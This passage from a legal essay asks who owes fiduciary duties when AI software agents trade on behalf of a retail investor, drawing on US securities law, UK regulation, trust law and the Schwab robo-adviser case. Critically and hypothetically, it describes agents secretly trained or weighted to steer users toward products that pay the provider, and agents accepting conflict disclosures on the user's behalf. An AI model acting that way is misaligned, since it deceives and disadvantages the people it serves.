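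Pash would probably recover much less than $250,000 in cash. The recipient could return any unsold tokens, but the rest sold for only about $40,000, and under Article 12 good-faith buyers could generally keep what they bought. An innocent recipient who has spent the money sometimes has a defense, but it would be weak here because someone who asks for 4 SOL and receives tokens worth $250,000 should suspect an error.

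Pash at least knew the recipient's X account. If Ana's agent sends $4,000 of stablecoins to the wrong address, she may have a good claim to recover them but no way to identify who received them.

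## Who owes the fiduciary duty: broker, provider, developer or nobody

If a bad trade binds Ana and she can't get her money back from the other side, she may try to recover it from the firms that helped make the trade. Their terms of use probably disclaim liability for most of her loss. A fiduciary duty, which would require them to put her interests first, would be harder to escape. The candidates are the broker that holds the account, the provider of the software agent, the model developer and Ana herself.

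### By category or on the facts

Some people are fiduciaries because of the position they hold. The main examples here are trustees and agents in the legal sense, and US law adds investment advisers. A wallet provider that holds its users' tokens on trust, as Cryptopia did, belongs in this group even if it never calls itself a trustee.

Courts can also find a fiduciary relationship on the facts of a case. They look for someone who undertook to act for another person and had discretion over that person's interests. Suppose Ana's neighbor, a retired accountant, offers to look after her savings while she is abroad, and she gives him her password. A court could well find him a fiduciary, even though he has no license and signed nothing, because he agreed to act for her and chose what to do with her money. He would probably also be her agent in law, since the two routes overlap. If he had only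 told her that he liked a certain stock, he would not be a fiduciary.

Courts differ on how clear the undertaking must be. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders were not fiduciaries. The dealers were selling cars for their own profit and had not undertaken to put the customer first, even if the customer trusted them to find a good loan. Courts in some US states give more weight to trust and dependence, but they also seldom find a fiduciary duty between a business and its customer.

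### Advisers and publishers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as a person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The US Supreme Court has treated such advisers as fiduciaries since 1963. In *Abrahamson v. Fleschner* (1977), a federal appeals court held that a firm that trades for its clients without consulting them is also an adviser. A provider therefore cannot escape the definition by arguing that its software trades for clients without giving them advice.

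SEC staff read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit. A monthly subscription to an AI product could count, even if the subscriber mostly uses it for things other than investment advice. Advice also doesn't have to be the firm's main business, but the firm must give it more than rarely.

The Investment Advisers Act excludes from its definition of an adviser brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. It also excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications of general and regular circulation. The leading case on publishers is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after convictions that included misappropriating a client's money, but he kept selling investment newsletters, and the SEC tried to stop him. The Supreme Court held that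 the exclusion covered the newsletters as long as Lowe's communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". Lowe did not tailor his commentary to any subscriber's portfolio.

A software agent that reads Ana's balances and picks trades to suit her goals gives personalized advice, which Lowe's newsletter did not. The publisher's exclusion would fit a website that shows every visitor the same list of stocks, even if an AI model compiled it.

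Software that sends every customer the same signals is a harder case. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the federal appeals court in New York considered a program that signaled when to trade currency futures, which the seller had urged buyers to follow without second-guessing. Under a similar statute for commodities, the court held that the seller had to register, and that the First Amendment did not excuse it, because the seller expected customers to follow the signals mechanically. With a software agent, the customer may not even have to act, because the program places the order itself.

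### The lighter duty of brokers

Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or an investment strategy, without putting its own interests first. The broker does not have to monitor the account afterward unless it has agreed to. If the broker makes no recommendation, the regulation does not apply. Robinhood must still carry out Ana's order properly and look for the best price reasonably available, but it does not have to stop her from making a foolish trade.

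The law is similar in most states. Henryk de Kwiatkowski lost more than $200 million betting on the dollar through the broker Bear Stearns, and a jury awarded him $111.5 million. A federal appeals court reversed the award in 2002 because a broker ordinarily has no duty to monitor an account in which the customer makes the decisions. But a broker who takes over an account in practice owes the same duties as one with formal discretion, whatever the contract calls the account, as a federal court in Michigan explained in *Leib v. Merrill Lynch* (1978).

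Massachusetts goes further and makes brokers fiduciaries when they give investment advice. Robinhood challenged that rule after the state accused it of using gamelike features to encourage trading, and the state's highest court upheld the rule in 2023. Ana's rights against her broker may therefore depend on where she lives.

### ERISA's functional test

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' retirement plans. Under ERISA, a person is a fiduciary, whatever his job title, "to the extent" that he has discretion over running the plan, has any authority or control over its assets, or gives it investment advice for pay. A firm can be a fiduciary when it chooses a plan's investments but not when it negotiates its own fee before the plan hires it.

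ERISA does not cover Ana's $10,000, because it is her own money and not part of a workplace plan. If it were in a plan, a provider whose software could trade it would struggle to deny having authority or control over the assets. The part of ERISA's fiduciary test that covers authority or control over assets does not mention discretion. The provider could still set its subscription price like any other business.

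### Ana's accounts, candidate by candidate

Suppose Ana tells the software to "grow my $10,000" and turns off trade approval. The table shows who, if anyone, likely owes her a fiduciary duty under federal law and the common law of most states. In the managed account, the adviser is also the provider.

| Is this candidate Ana's fiduciary for investment decisions? | Connected account, outside agent | Connected account, Robinhood's own agent | Managed account |
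|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Probably not | Arguable, because Robinhood is also the provider | Probably not |
| Provider | Arguable | Arguable, with a stronger case | Yes |
| Model developer | Only if it is also the provider | Probably not | Probably not |
| Ana | No | No | No |

In a managed account, the adviser clearly owes the fiduciary duty because it is registered and has taken discretion over the money. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that robo-advisers, firms that manage portfolios by algorithm with little human contact, owe the same fiduciary duties as other advisers.

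In a connected account, who owes the duty depends largely on what Ana typed. If she names a stock and tells the agent to buy $100 of it every time the price drops by 2%, she has made the investment decision and the software carries it out. If she types "grow my $10,000", the software has to decide what to buy. The provider of an outside agent would argue that it sells a general-purpose product and is not in the business of investment advice. That argument weakens as more customers use the product to pick investments. SIFMA (2026), the US securities industry's trade association, describes an "inflection point" at which a firm that has only developed software starts trading or handling orders for others. SIFMA was writing about crypto markets, but the idea applies equally well to investment agents.

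Robinhood's role as broker for an outside agent is more limited. Its sample instruction is a kind of strategy, but it doesn't name a stock and it goes to everyone, so it is probably not a recommendation to Ana. It would be more like a recommendation if the app suggested it to her because of the shares she already owned.

If Robinhood's own agent proposes a trade and waits for Ana's approval, the proposal looks like a broker's recommendation, which would be subject to Regulation Best Interest. If she has turned approval off, the agent chooses and makes trades without her. The SEC explained in 2019 that advice is not "solely incidental" to brokerage when a broker has unlimited discretion over an account, so Robinhood might then be acting as an adviser and owe her a fiduciary duty.

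Robinhood's best reply is that the discretion is Ana's, because she chose the model and the goal, and the software is her tool. A robo-adviser, by contrast, designs the strategy and promises to run it. This reply is convincing when a customer writes detailed rules. With an instruction as vague as "grow my $10,000", it is hard to identify any investment judgment Ana made.

A model developer that only supplies its model to Robinhood has promised Ana nothing and may know nothing about her beyond the text of a request. If it secretly trained the model to favor a sponsor's shares, that might be fraud, but misconduct alone does not create a fiduciary duty. A developer that offers Ana the agent directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is in the same position as a provider.

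Ana can't owe a fiduciary duty to herself. If the $10,000 were her mother's and Ana managed it under a power of attorney, Ana would be the fiduciary, and connecting a software agent would not end her duty. When the money in the connected account is her own, quite possibly nobody owes her a fiduciary duty for the choice of investments.

### The letter to the SEC

According to Roberts in *Fortune*, Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice. That is probably right about Robinhood itself when the agents come from outside, but it leaves open what the agents' providers owe. Three months before Robinhood launched its own agents, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC about this in a June 23 letter to Chairman Paul Atkins (Office of Representative Foster, 2026). They asked 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. The letter does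 not name Robinhood, but it repeats the wording of Robinhood's disclaimer almost exactly.

Four of the questions concern who owes what:

- What obligations and liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors?
- Does a customer's use of a third-party agent relieve the broker of any of its duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker, dealer or adviser?
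- Must agents, or the people who provide or control them, act in the user's best interest or assume fiduciary duties?

Only the people and companies involved could register or owe duties. The lawmakers' second question is the most useful because Robinhood's terms assume an answer to it. The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC has enough authority or needs new legislation.

The SEC does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no reply by August 13, and none seems to have emerged since. The SEC may have replied privately, and it has no obligation to reply because the letter is a request from members of the minority party.

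Atkins said more generally in a speech in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. As elmerdata.ai points out, this principle does not settle the case of an outside agent that the customer connects herself. It applies more clearly to the agents that Robinhood launched in September, because Robinhood deployed those itself. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, Atkins has also raised the possibility of rules on how the broker and dealer definitions apply to trading software. Such rules might answer part of the third question, but not whether a provider is an investment adviser.

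Firms should not treat the silence as permission. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA says its rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply when its members use generative AI. The SEC's director of investment management told advisers in October not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Any formal answer would now come from a two-member commission, because Hester Peirce, who had received a copy of the letter, left in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

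### Can courts do it without a statute?

Scholars disagree about whether courts could fill the gap. William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that they already can. A court would look at how a company markets and designs its AI system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. If these facts show that the system invited the trust people place in a fiduciary, the deployer (the company that put the system in front of the user) would owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, but only for what the system undertook to do.

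In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) agree that these companies should owe a duty of loyalty. But they think the common law is unlikely to impose one because, they argue, agency requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions. They want Congress to create the duty by statute.

Their reason is weak. The Restatement requires an agent in law to act subject to the principal's control, but a principal can exercise that control by giving instructions at the start and keeping the right to change them. People who hire a real estate agent don't supervise each phone call. Ana can likewise instruct her software agent, pause it and disconnect it. Fiduciary duties can also arise outside agency. A trustee owes strict duties to a beneficiary who may have no control over the trustee.

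A better reason for the same conclusion is that the provider may never have agreed to act for Ana. Under the Restatement, a contract's label doesn't decide whether a relationship is agency, so a provider can't avoid the duty just by calling its product a tool. But the terms are evidence of what the provider undertook, and a court that reasoned as in *Hopcraft* would want other evidence that the provider had agreed to act for her.

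Marks would base the duty partly on what the software tells the user. Suppose Ana asks her agent whose side it is on, and it replies that it will always put her interests first. A court could plausibly treat that as the provider's own statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that case concerned careless information, and a promise of loyalty is a much larger commitment. This approach could also have the awkward result that a provider owes a fiduciary duty to Ana but not to another user, Ben, because he never asked the question. A provider could reduce that risk by training or instructing the software not to make such promises.

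Marketing and reliance would matter too. Robinhood offers its agents specifically for trading, whereas a customer who connects a general-purpose chatbot has decided for herself to use it that way. Under Marks's approach, a fiduciary claim would therefore be easier to make against Robinhood than against the chatbot's provider. But the phrase "institutional power" on Robinhood's product page sounds more like a claim about the tool's strength than a promise of loyalty.

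Marks also argues that companies should not be able to disclaim these duties in boilerplate terms. This is an attractive proposal, because a company that profits from a customer's trust should not be able to escape the duties that come with it through a document she will never read. But courts seem unlikely to adopt it. The Celsius ruling was about who owned the crypto, but it shows that a judge may give such terms more weight than a company's public statements. The argument is stronger if the provider is legally an investment adviser, because the Advisers Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act.

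Courts probably have the power to find these duties, as Marks argues, but most will probably hesitate to use it, as Genasci Smith and colleagues argue. Their proposed statute would follow ERISA's "to the extent" test, apply only within the task the user delegated, and begin with fields such as finance and healthcare. It would cover developers and deployers, with obligations that range from disclosing commercial ties to obtaining consent for high-stakes actions. But it would apply to a company only when the agent is "under its control". OpenAI could argue that an agent running inside Robinhood's app is under Robinhood's control, so the statute might miss some of the developers it is meant to cover.

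A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would also require agents with access to sensitive accounts to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). For investments, Congress may not need to act first, because the Advisers Act already defines advisers by what they do. The SEC could explain when the provider of a trading agent meets that definition. New legislation would matter more for an agent that spends Ana's money on flights or headphones, which are not securities.

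### The UK

UK regulators have given a more direct answer, though mainly about who needs a license. On October 30, 2026, the regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together. On November 24, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its own expectations for financial services, which apply to technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms.

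The FCA is mainly concerned with the point at which an agent stops giving information and starts acting. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that once an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it must work out which of those activities need authorisation. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt the firm. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change. The FCA's position addresses the outside agent more directly than Atkins's principle does, because it applies to the provider whether or not a broker deployed the software.

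Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for AI systems they buy from others, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use an agent to act for them. A firm should work out how to recognize the agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. If Ana lived in London, her broker would have to consider these questions even if it had no part in choosing her agent.

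The FCA referred firms to its Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The duty is broader than Regulation Best Interest because it applies even when a firm has made no recommendation. However, it does not make the firm a fiduciary, and the firm may still make a reasonable profit from its customers.

Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a customer can generally undo an agreement with an authorised firm, such as a regulated broker, and recover her money if an unauthorised firm's regulated activity led her into it, unless a court finds it fair to enforce the agreement. In *Adams v Options UK* (2021), a truck driver used this rule to unwind a pension arrangement that an unauthorised firm had steered him into. No court appears to have applied the rule to trades by a software agent.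 If one did, Ana might recover from her broker without proving that anyone was her fiduciary, and brokers would have a strong reason to check whose agents they accept.

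## The duty of loyalty: conflicts of interest built into software

A firm that owes Ana a fiduciary duty may charge her for its work, but the duty of loyalty limits the other ways it can make money from her. Under the no-conflict rule, the firm must avoid situations where its own interest may conflict with its duty. Under the no-profit rule, it must hand over any profit it makes from its position. Ana can waive either rule by giving informed consent.

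### Why honesty is no defence

English judges developed these rules, and US law applies similar ones to trustees and legal agents. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease of a market's profits for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The judge, Lord King, did not accuse the trustee of fraud but still made him give up the benefit of the new lease, even though the child could not have had it. Lord King said the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", because otherwise trustees would have little reason to try hard to renew leases for children.

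The House of Lords went further in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966). Boardman was a solicitor for a family trust that owned a minority of the shares in a badly run company. He and one of the trust's beneficiaries bought control of the company with their own money and reorganized it. According to LawProf's case notes, they acted in good faith and the trust's shares also rose in value. Another beneficiary sued for his share of their profits and won, although the court allowed them some payment for their work.

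Lord Upjohn, one of the two dissenting judges, thought the no-conflict rule should apply only where a reasonable person would see "a real sensible possibility of conflict". Later courts have often used his test, which excludes remote and theoretical conflicts.

The UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) explains that loyalty rules protect fiduciaries from temptation. A court can rarely tell afterward whether a fiduciary's own interest affected his decision, and he usually has most of the evidence. The defendants had left two firms and taken over their work recovering a dead businessman's assets for his family. They wanted the court to ask whether they would have made the same profit without breaching their duties. All seven judges dismissed their appeal, and the majority refused to change the rule.

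An older judgment that the court quoted bases the no-conflict rule on the danger that a fiduciary will follow his own interest, "human nature being what it is". The program's provider has something to gain from Ana's trades, though the program itself does not, and the provider's employees decide what the program is built to achieve.

### Consent, and what the SEC requires

A principal can know about a profit without consenting to it. If Ana reads in a newspaper that a fund pays her adviser to recommend it, she has not agreed to let the adviser keep the money. Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent in law who seeks the principal's consent must act in good faith, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and deal fairly. The consent must cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect.

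US investment advisers mostly deal with conflicts by disclosing them. In an interpretation of their duties, the SEC (2019) said an adviser must eliminate a conflict or at least expose it through "full and fair disclosure". The disclosure must be specific enough for the client to decide whether to accept the conflict. An adviser that already receives payments from a fund cannot disclose only that it "may" receive them.

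Ana can consent to a conflict by keeping her account open after the adviser tells her about it. The adviser does not have to check that she understood, but it cannot rely on her consent if it knew or should have known that she didn't. This is a weak standard, since many clients never read the documents. But consent does not excuse bad advice, because the adviser must still act in her best interest. If a conflict is too complex to explain to her, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until she can give informed consent.

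The SEC originally proposed that advisers must put the client's interest "first", but the final interpretation says they must not "subordinate" it to their own. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2019), Commissioner Robert Jackson and the SEC's Investor Advocate worried that the interpretation did not go far enough. The change could matter when two funds are equally good for Ana but only one pays the adviser. Choosing the fund that pays arguably doesn't subordinate her interest, but the adviser would still need her consent to keep the payment.

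### How a program can be disloyal without a motive

The SEC's interpretation covers conflicts that might influence an adviser "consciously or unconsciously", so a firm can have a conflict even if nobody there intends to favor the firm. With software, the conflict can come from the objective the developers give it. Trading firms pay Robinhood for sending them customers' orders, so Robinhood earns more when its customers trade more. If a company in that position kept adjusting its agent to raise revenue, the agent would probably end up trading more often, even if nobody had told it to. Robinhood's incentive does not show that it has done this.

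A default setting can have a similar effect. The provider might ship its agent with an instruction to keep spare cash at an affiliated bank, and most customers would never change it.

A program can also rank products that pay the provider above products that don't. Suppose Ana's agent compares two funds that are identical except for their costs. On her $10,000, fund A costs $10 a year. Fund B costs $15 and pays the provider $10. The agent picks the fund with the higher score:

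score = −(cost to Ana) + *w* × (payment to the provider).

Fund A scores −10, and fund B scores −15 + 10*w*. If *w* is 0.2, fund A wins, and the payment makes no difference to Ana. If *w* is above 0.5, fund B wins and she pays $5 more a year. The formula contains no explicit instruction to favor the provider, and a customer who sees only the chosen fund can't tell what *w* is.

Bad data can also lead software to favor a firm's own products. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a proposed rule, describes an algorithm that uses current, lower costs for the firm's own funds but outdated, higher costs for identical funds from competitors. The algorithm then recommends the firm's funds, whether or not anyone intended that.

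In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) counts loyalty among the problems that software agents share with human agents, and warns that designing incentives for software agents may not work. A share of Ana's profits might make a human broker more careful with her money, but it would not motivate a program. The share could still influence the provider, which decides how the program works.

### Schwab's robo-adviser

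Charles Schwab, a large US broker, launched the robo-adviser Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in 2015. It charged no advisory fee, but each of its model portfolios kept between 6% and 29.4% of the client's money in cash, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022). Schwab set these percentages in advance so that its affiliated bank would earn at least a minimum amount.

According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved its robo-adviser clients' cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab kept the difference between the interest on those loans and the interest it paid the clients.

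From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held, and that the service would seek "optimal" returns. It advertised the service as having no hidden fees. Its own data showed that under most market conditions, clients would earn less for the same risk because of the cash.

Three Schwab companies agreed in June 2022 to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, with the rest made up of profits and interest. They neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Charles Schwab said in *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) that the product let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for letting Schwab hold some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide that it earned revenue.

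That would have been a reasonable bargain if clients had understood it. The SEC objected to what Schwab told them, and did not claim that an adviser may never earn money on a client's cash. In the notes to its 2022 statement, Schwab discloses that the cash earns it income and lowers performance under certain market conditions. A client who had read that in 2015 could have compared the cost with another firm's fee.

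Schwab's employees chose the percentages, so investigators could look for the reasons in the company's records. If a language model learned during training to prefer a provider's products, there might be no record of why, and investigators would have to test how the model behaves.

### What the cash would cost Ana

Suppose Ana puts her $10,000 in a similar account that keeps 10% in cash. The bank pays her 0.5% on the $1,000 and lends it out at 3%, so the firm earns

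$1,000 × (3% − 0.5%) = $25 a year.

Michael Kitces, a financial adviser and blogger quoted by ThinkAdvisor, estimates that most robo-advisers charge about 0.25%, which is also $25 on $10,000. The firm therefore earns as much from the "free" account as it would from an ordinary fee. The table compares what Ana has after a year with what she would have in an account that invests everything and charges the fee.

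| Account | Investments rise 7% | Investments fall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in cash, no fee | $10,635 | $8,205 |
| Fully invested, 0.25% fee | $10,675 | $7,975 |

The account with cash does worse whenever the investments return more than 3%. If they return 7% a year, Ana would be about $700 behind after ten years.

Cash protects her when the market falls, but a safe investment outside Schwab's bank could do so equally well. If she put the $1,000 in a money market fund that paid 3%, she would earn $30 a year instead of $5. The conflict costs her $25 a year even if holding 10% in cash is a good idea.

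### The SEC's 2023 proposal

The SEC cited the Schwab case when it proposed new rules for brokers and advisers in July 2023. The commissioners voted 3–2 to publish the proposal, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts* (2023). The rules would have applied to any technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment behavior when a firm used it to deal with investors.

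A firm would first have had to determine whether the technology took the firm's own interest into account at all. In the example of the two funds, any *w* above zero would have been a conflict. The firm would then have had to determine whether the conflict put its interest ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, because disclosing it would not have been enough.

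The provider of Ana's agent could eliminate the conflict by removing the payment from the formula, or neutralize it by giving her costs more weight. If *w* is 0.8, fund B scores higher than fund A, −7 to −10. If the provider then doubles the weight on Ana's costs, fund A scores higher, −20 to −22.

Firms would also have had to test the technology before using it and periodically afterward. One method was to run the software with and without information about the firm's revenue and compare the results. In *Rukhadze*, the UK Supreme Court treated claims about what a fiduciary would otherwise have done as speculation, but software can sometimes be run again under different conditions, which makes such claims easier to check, provided someone other than the provider can run the test. The SEC said that a firm that couldn't tell whether its software put the firm first should generally eliminate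 or neutralize the conflict.

The proposal would have covered Robinhood's own trading agent even if Robinhood acted only as a broker and made no recommendation. It would have covered the provider of an outside agent only if that provider had to register as an adviser or broker.

Critics objected mainly to the breadth of the SEC's definitions. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, they could cover almost every interaction with a client. That criticism was fair, because the SEC's own examples included a spreadsheet that used past market returns to suggest how to divide a client's money. The SEC chose a broad definition because a firm may not know which of thousands of inputs matters until it tests them. But it could have required the full process only for software that makes or recommends trades.

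Commissioner Uyeda (2023) refused to support the proposal. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to its broad and prescriptive compliance burdens, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

In June 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others, including the safeguarding rule, in a notice with the same title (SEC, 2025). It said any future action would start with a new proposal. Advisers remain subject to the 2019 interpretation, which already requires them to reduce conflicts they can't adequately explain. The withdrawal therefore matters most for brokers whose customers make their own investment decisions.

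### Four obligations for software agents

Genasci Smith and colleagues, whose August 2026 brief calls for a statutory duty of loyalty, propose at least four obligations for the developers and deployers of software agents:

1. They must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. They must not let the agent steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
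3. They may use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. They must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields such as finance.

The second obligation is weaker than the no-conflict rule. It would let a travel agent program book a partner's hotel if the hotel was just as good and no more expensive, and if the provider disclosed the partnership. The brief's example of a breach is a program that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper hotels with better reviews.

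The third is closer to *Boardman*, because a provider could breach it without harming anyone. If Ana's provider sold records of her orders to a trading firm, it would profit from information it had only because she trusted it with her trades. The fourth has less to do with loyalty, since a completely loyal agent can still make a serious mistake.

### Is disclosure enough?

Robinhood argued in a 2021 letter to the SEC that investors can deal with conflicts of interest when firms adequately disclose them. Disclosure also lets people choose, and some would accept a conflict in return for a free service.

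Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative they can switch to. Users also may not see the options that a software agent rejected. Disclosure would probably have worked for Schwab's cash allocation, a single stable percentage that a client could compare with a fee, but it works less well for an agent that ranks different products every day.

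The software may even accept the disclosure on Ana's behalf. According to the brief, users may let agents agree to a website's terms without checking with them first. If the provider's own program clicks "I agree" to the provider's conflict, Ana has probably not given informed consent, because nobody has told her about the conflict.

### Does every product have a conflict?

The SEC conceded in 2023 that some conflicts are inherent in the business. An adviser that charges a percentage of a client's assets has a reason to discourage her from withdrawing money, even to pay off an expensive debt. A rule against every conflict would therefore prohibit nearly every paid adviser.

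But fiduciary law lets clients consent to conflicts, and an ordinary fee is easy to understand. Ana knows that her adviser charges 1%, and the charge appears on her statement, while a payment that changes how her agent ranks funds is hidden from her. A duty of loyalty could allow the fee and still prohibit ranking funds based on such payments.

### Duties to shareholders

Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook should owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they collect. The directors of such a company already owe duties to its shareholders. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that if the company makes money by keeping people online and showing them advertisements, it can't also be loyal to those people without changing its business.

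Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and finance companies already owe fiduciary duties to patients and clients alongside their duties to shareholders, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. Schwab, for example, has shareholders, but its advisory companies still owe duties to their clients. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a duty to customers limits what they can do for shareholders, as a tax or a safety rule does.

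This answers the legal part of the objection, but the commercial part remains. A provider that charges Ana $20 a month for its agent could probably accept a duty of loyalty without changing much. A provider that gives her the agent for free and makes its money from payments by the funds the agent picks might have to start charging her.

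## The duty of care: prudence, delegation and supervision

A firm with no conflicts of interest can still lose Ana's money by testing its software badly or ignoring a warning. The duty of care covers these failures. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an investment adviser must base its advice on a reasonable understanding of the client's goals, seek the best execution of her trades, and monitor her account to the extent their relationship requires. Most states have written trustees' duty of care into a statute, which contains the most detailed US rules on delegating investment decisions.

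### The prudent investor rule

In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), a Massachusetts court did not hold trustees liable when shares they had bought in manufacturing and insurance companies lost value. The court wrote that trustees should observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs". According to Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* (*Louisiana Law Review*, 2026), courts generally applied this test to each investment separately for more than 160 years. A trustee could therefore be liable for one speculative purchase even if the rest of the trust did well.

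The Uniform Prudent Investor Act (UPIA), a model law from 1994, tells courts to look at the whole portfolio instead. The change follows from the mathematics of risk. Suppose one fund's yearly return has a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically strays from its average) of 15 percentage points, and a second fund's is 25. If the two funds move independently, a portfolio with 80% in the first and 20% in the second has a standard deviation of

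√((0.8 × 15)² + (0.2 × 25)²) = √(144 + 25) = 13 points.

Adding the riskier fund makes the portfolio safer than the first fund alone, though a court that looked only at the riskier fund might have called it reckless. Because diversification can reduce risk in this way, the UPIA requires trustees to diversify unless special circumstances make it better not to.

Courts applying the UPIA also judge a trustee's conduct by what she could have known at the time, not by how the investments turned out. Suppose Ana's sister puts $10,000 in trust for her son and names Ana as trustee. If Ana buys a diversified fund that suits the boy's needs and it falls 20% the next month, she has done nothing wrong. If she lets a software agent put all $10,000 into one new token and the token doubles, she has very likely breached her duty, though her nephew has no loss to claim. A good trading record would therefore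 not be enough to defend her use of the agent. A court would ask how she chose it, what limits she set and whether she read its reports.

### How a trustee may delegate

Trust law used to discourage trustees from letting others make investment decisions. The UPIA permits it if the trustee uses reasonable care, skill and caution in three steps:

1. choosing the agent;
2. setting the scope and terms of the delegation to fit the purposes of the trust;
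3. reviewing the agent's actions periodically.

A trustee who takes all three steps is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care in carrying out the delegation.

Suppose Ana hires an investment adviser for the trust. She checks its registration, record and fees, and sets written limits: at least 40% in bonds and no more than 5% in any single share. She reads the statement every quarter. If the adviser ignores the limits and loses $4,000 before the next statement arrives, her nephew's claim is against the adviser. If Ana hasn't opened a statement in three years, he can probably claim from her too, for any losses a review would have prevented.

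### Can the delegate be a program?

If software is a tool and not a person, Ana does not delegate when she uses it. She makes every investment herself and remains fully responsible.

This could leave her worse off than if she had hired a human. Suppose she picks a well-tested software agent, sets the same 5% limit and reviews it every quarter, but the agent puts $9,000 into one share anyway. If a human adviser had done that, those three steps would protect her. But if a court treats the agent's acts as her own, she has put 90% of a child's trust into one share. She could answer that the duty requires only care and that she took it. Accepting that defence seems fairer, but it would leave her nephew with nobody to sue unless he had a claim against the provider.

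Palkowski argues that a trustee can probably delegate to AI under the UPIA. The statute does not define "agent" or require the agent to be human. Courts that apply it ask whether the trustee chose, instructed and supervised the agent with care, and pay little attention to who or what did the work. Palkowski suggests that a trustee choosing a system might examine its past performance, data sources, risk controls and conflicts of interest, which is harder if nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions. The terms of the delegation should specify which assets the system may buy and how much risk it may take, and should leave major decisions to the trustee. The trustee's reviews should cover software updates as well as returns, because an update can change how the system behaves.

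This is a sensible checklist for trustees, but the legal argument is weaker. Palkowski reports no case in which the agent was a program, and ends by describing AI systems both as permissible agents and as "tools of delegated investment management". The rest of the UPIA's section on delegation suggests that a program cannot be an agent. Under it, an agent owes a duty to the trust and, by accepting the delegation, submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. A program cannot owe a duty or submit to a court. The statute can release a careful trustee from liability because the beneficiary can sue the agent instead.

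A better reading is that a trustee can delegate to the firm behind the software, if the firm accepts. A robo-adviser accepts when it signs a contract to manage the trust's account. The provider of an outside agent may not have accepted any delegation, and its terms may make the user bear every loss. Under the UPIA's official comments, a trustee could not prudently sign an agreement that leaves the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. Ana can accept that risk with her own $10,000, but agreeing to such terms for her nephew's money might itself breach her duty as trustee.

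### Tax software at Wealthfront and Betterment

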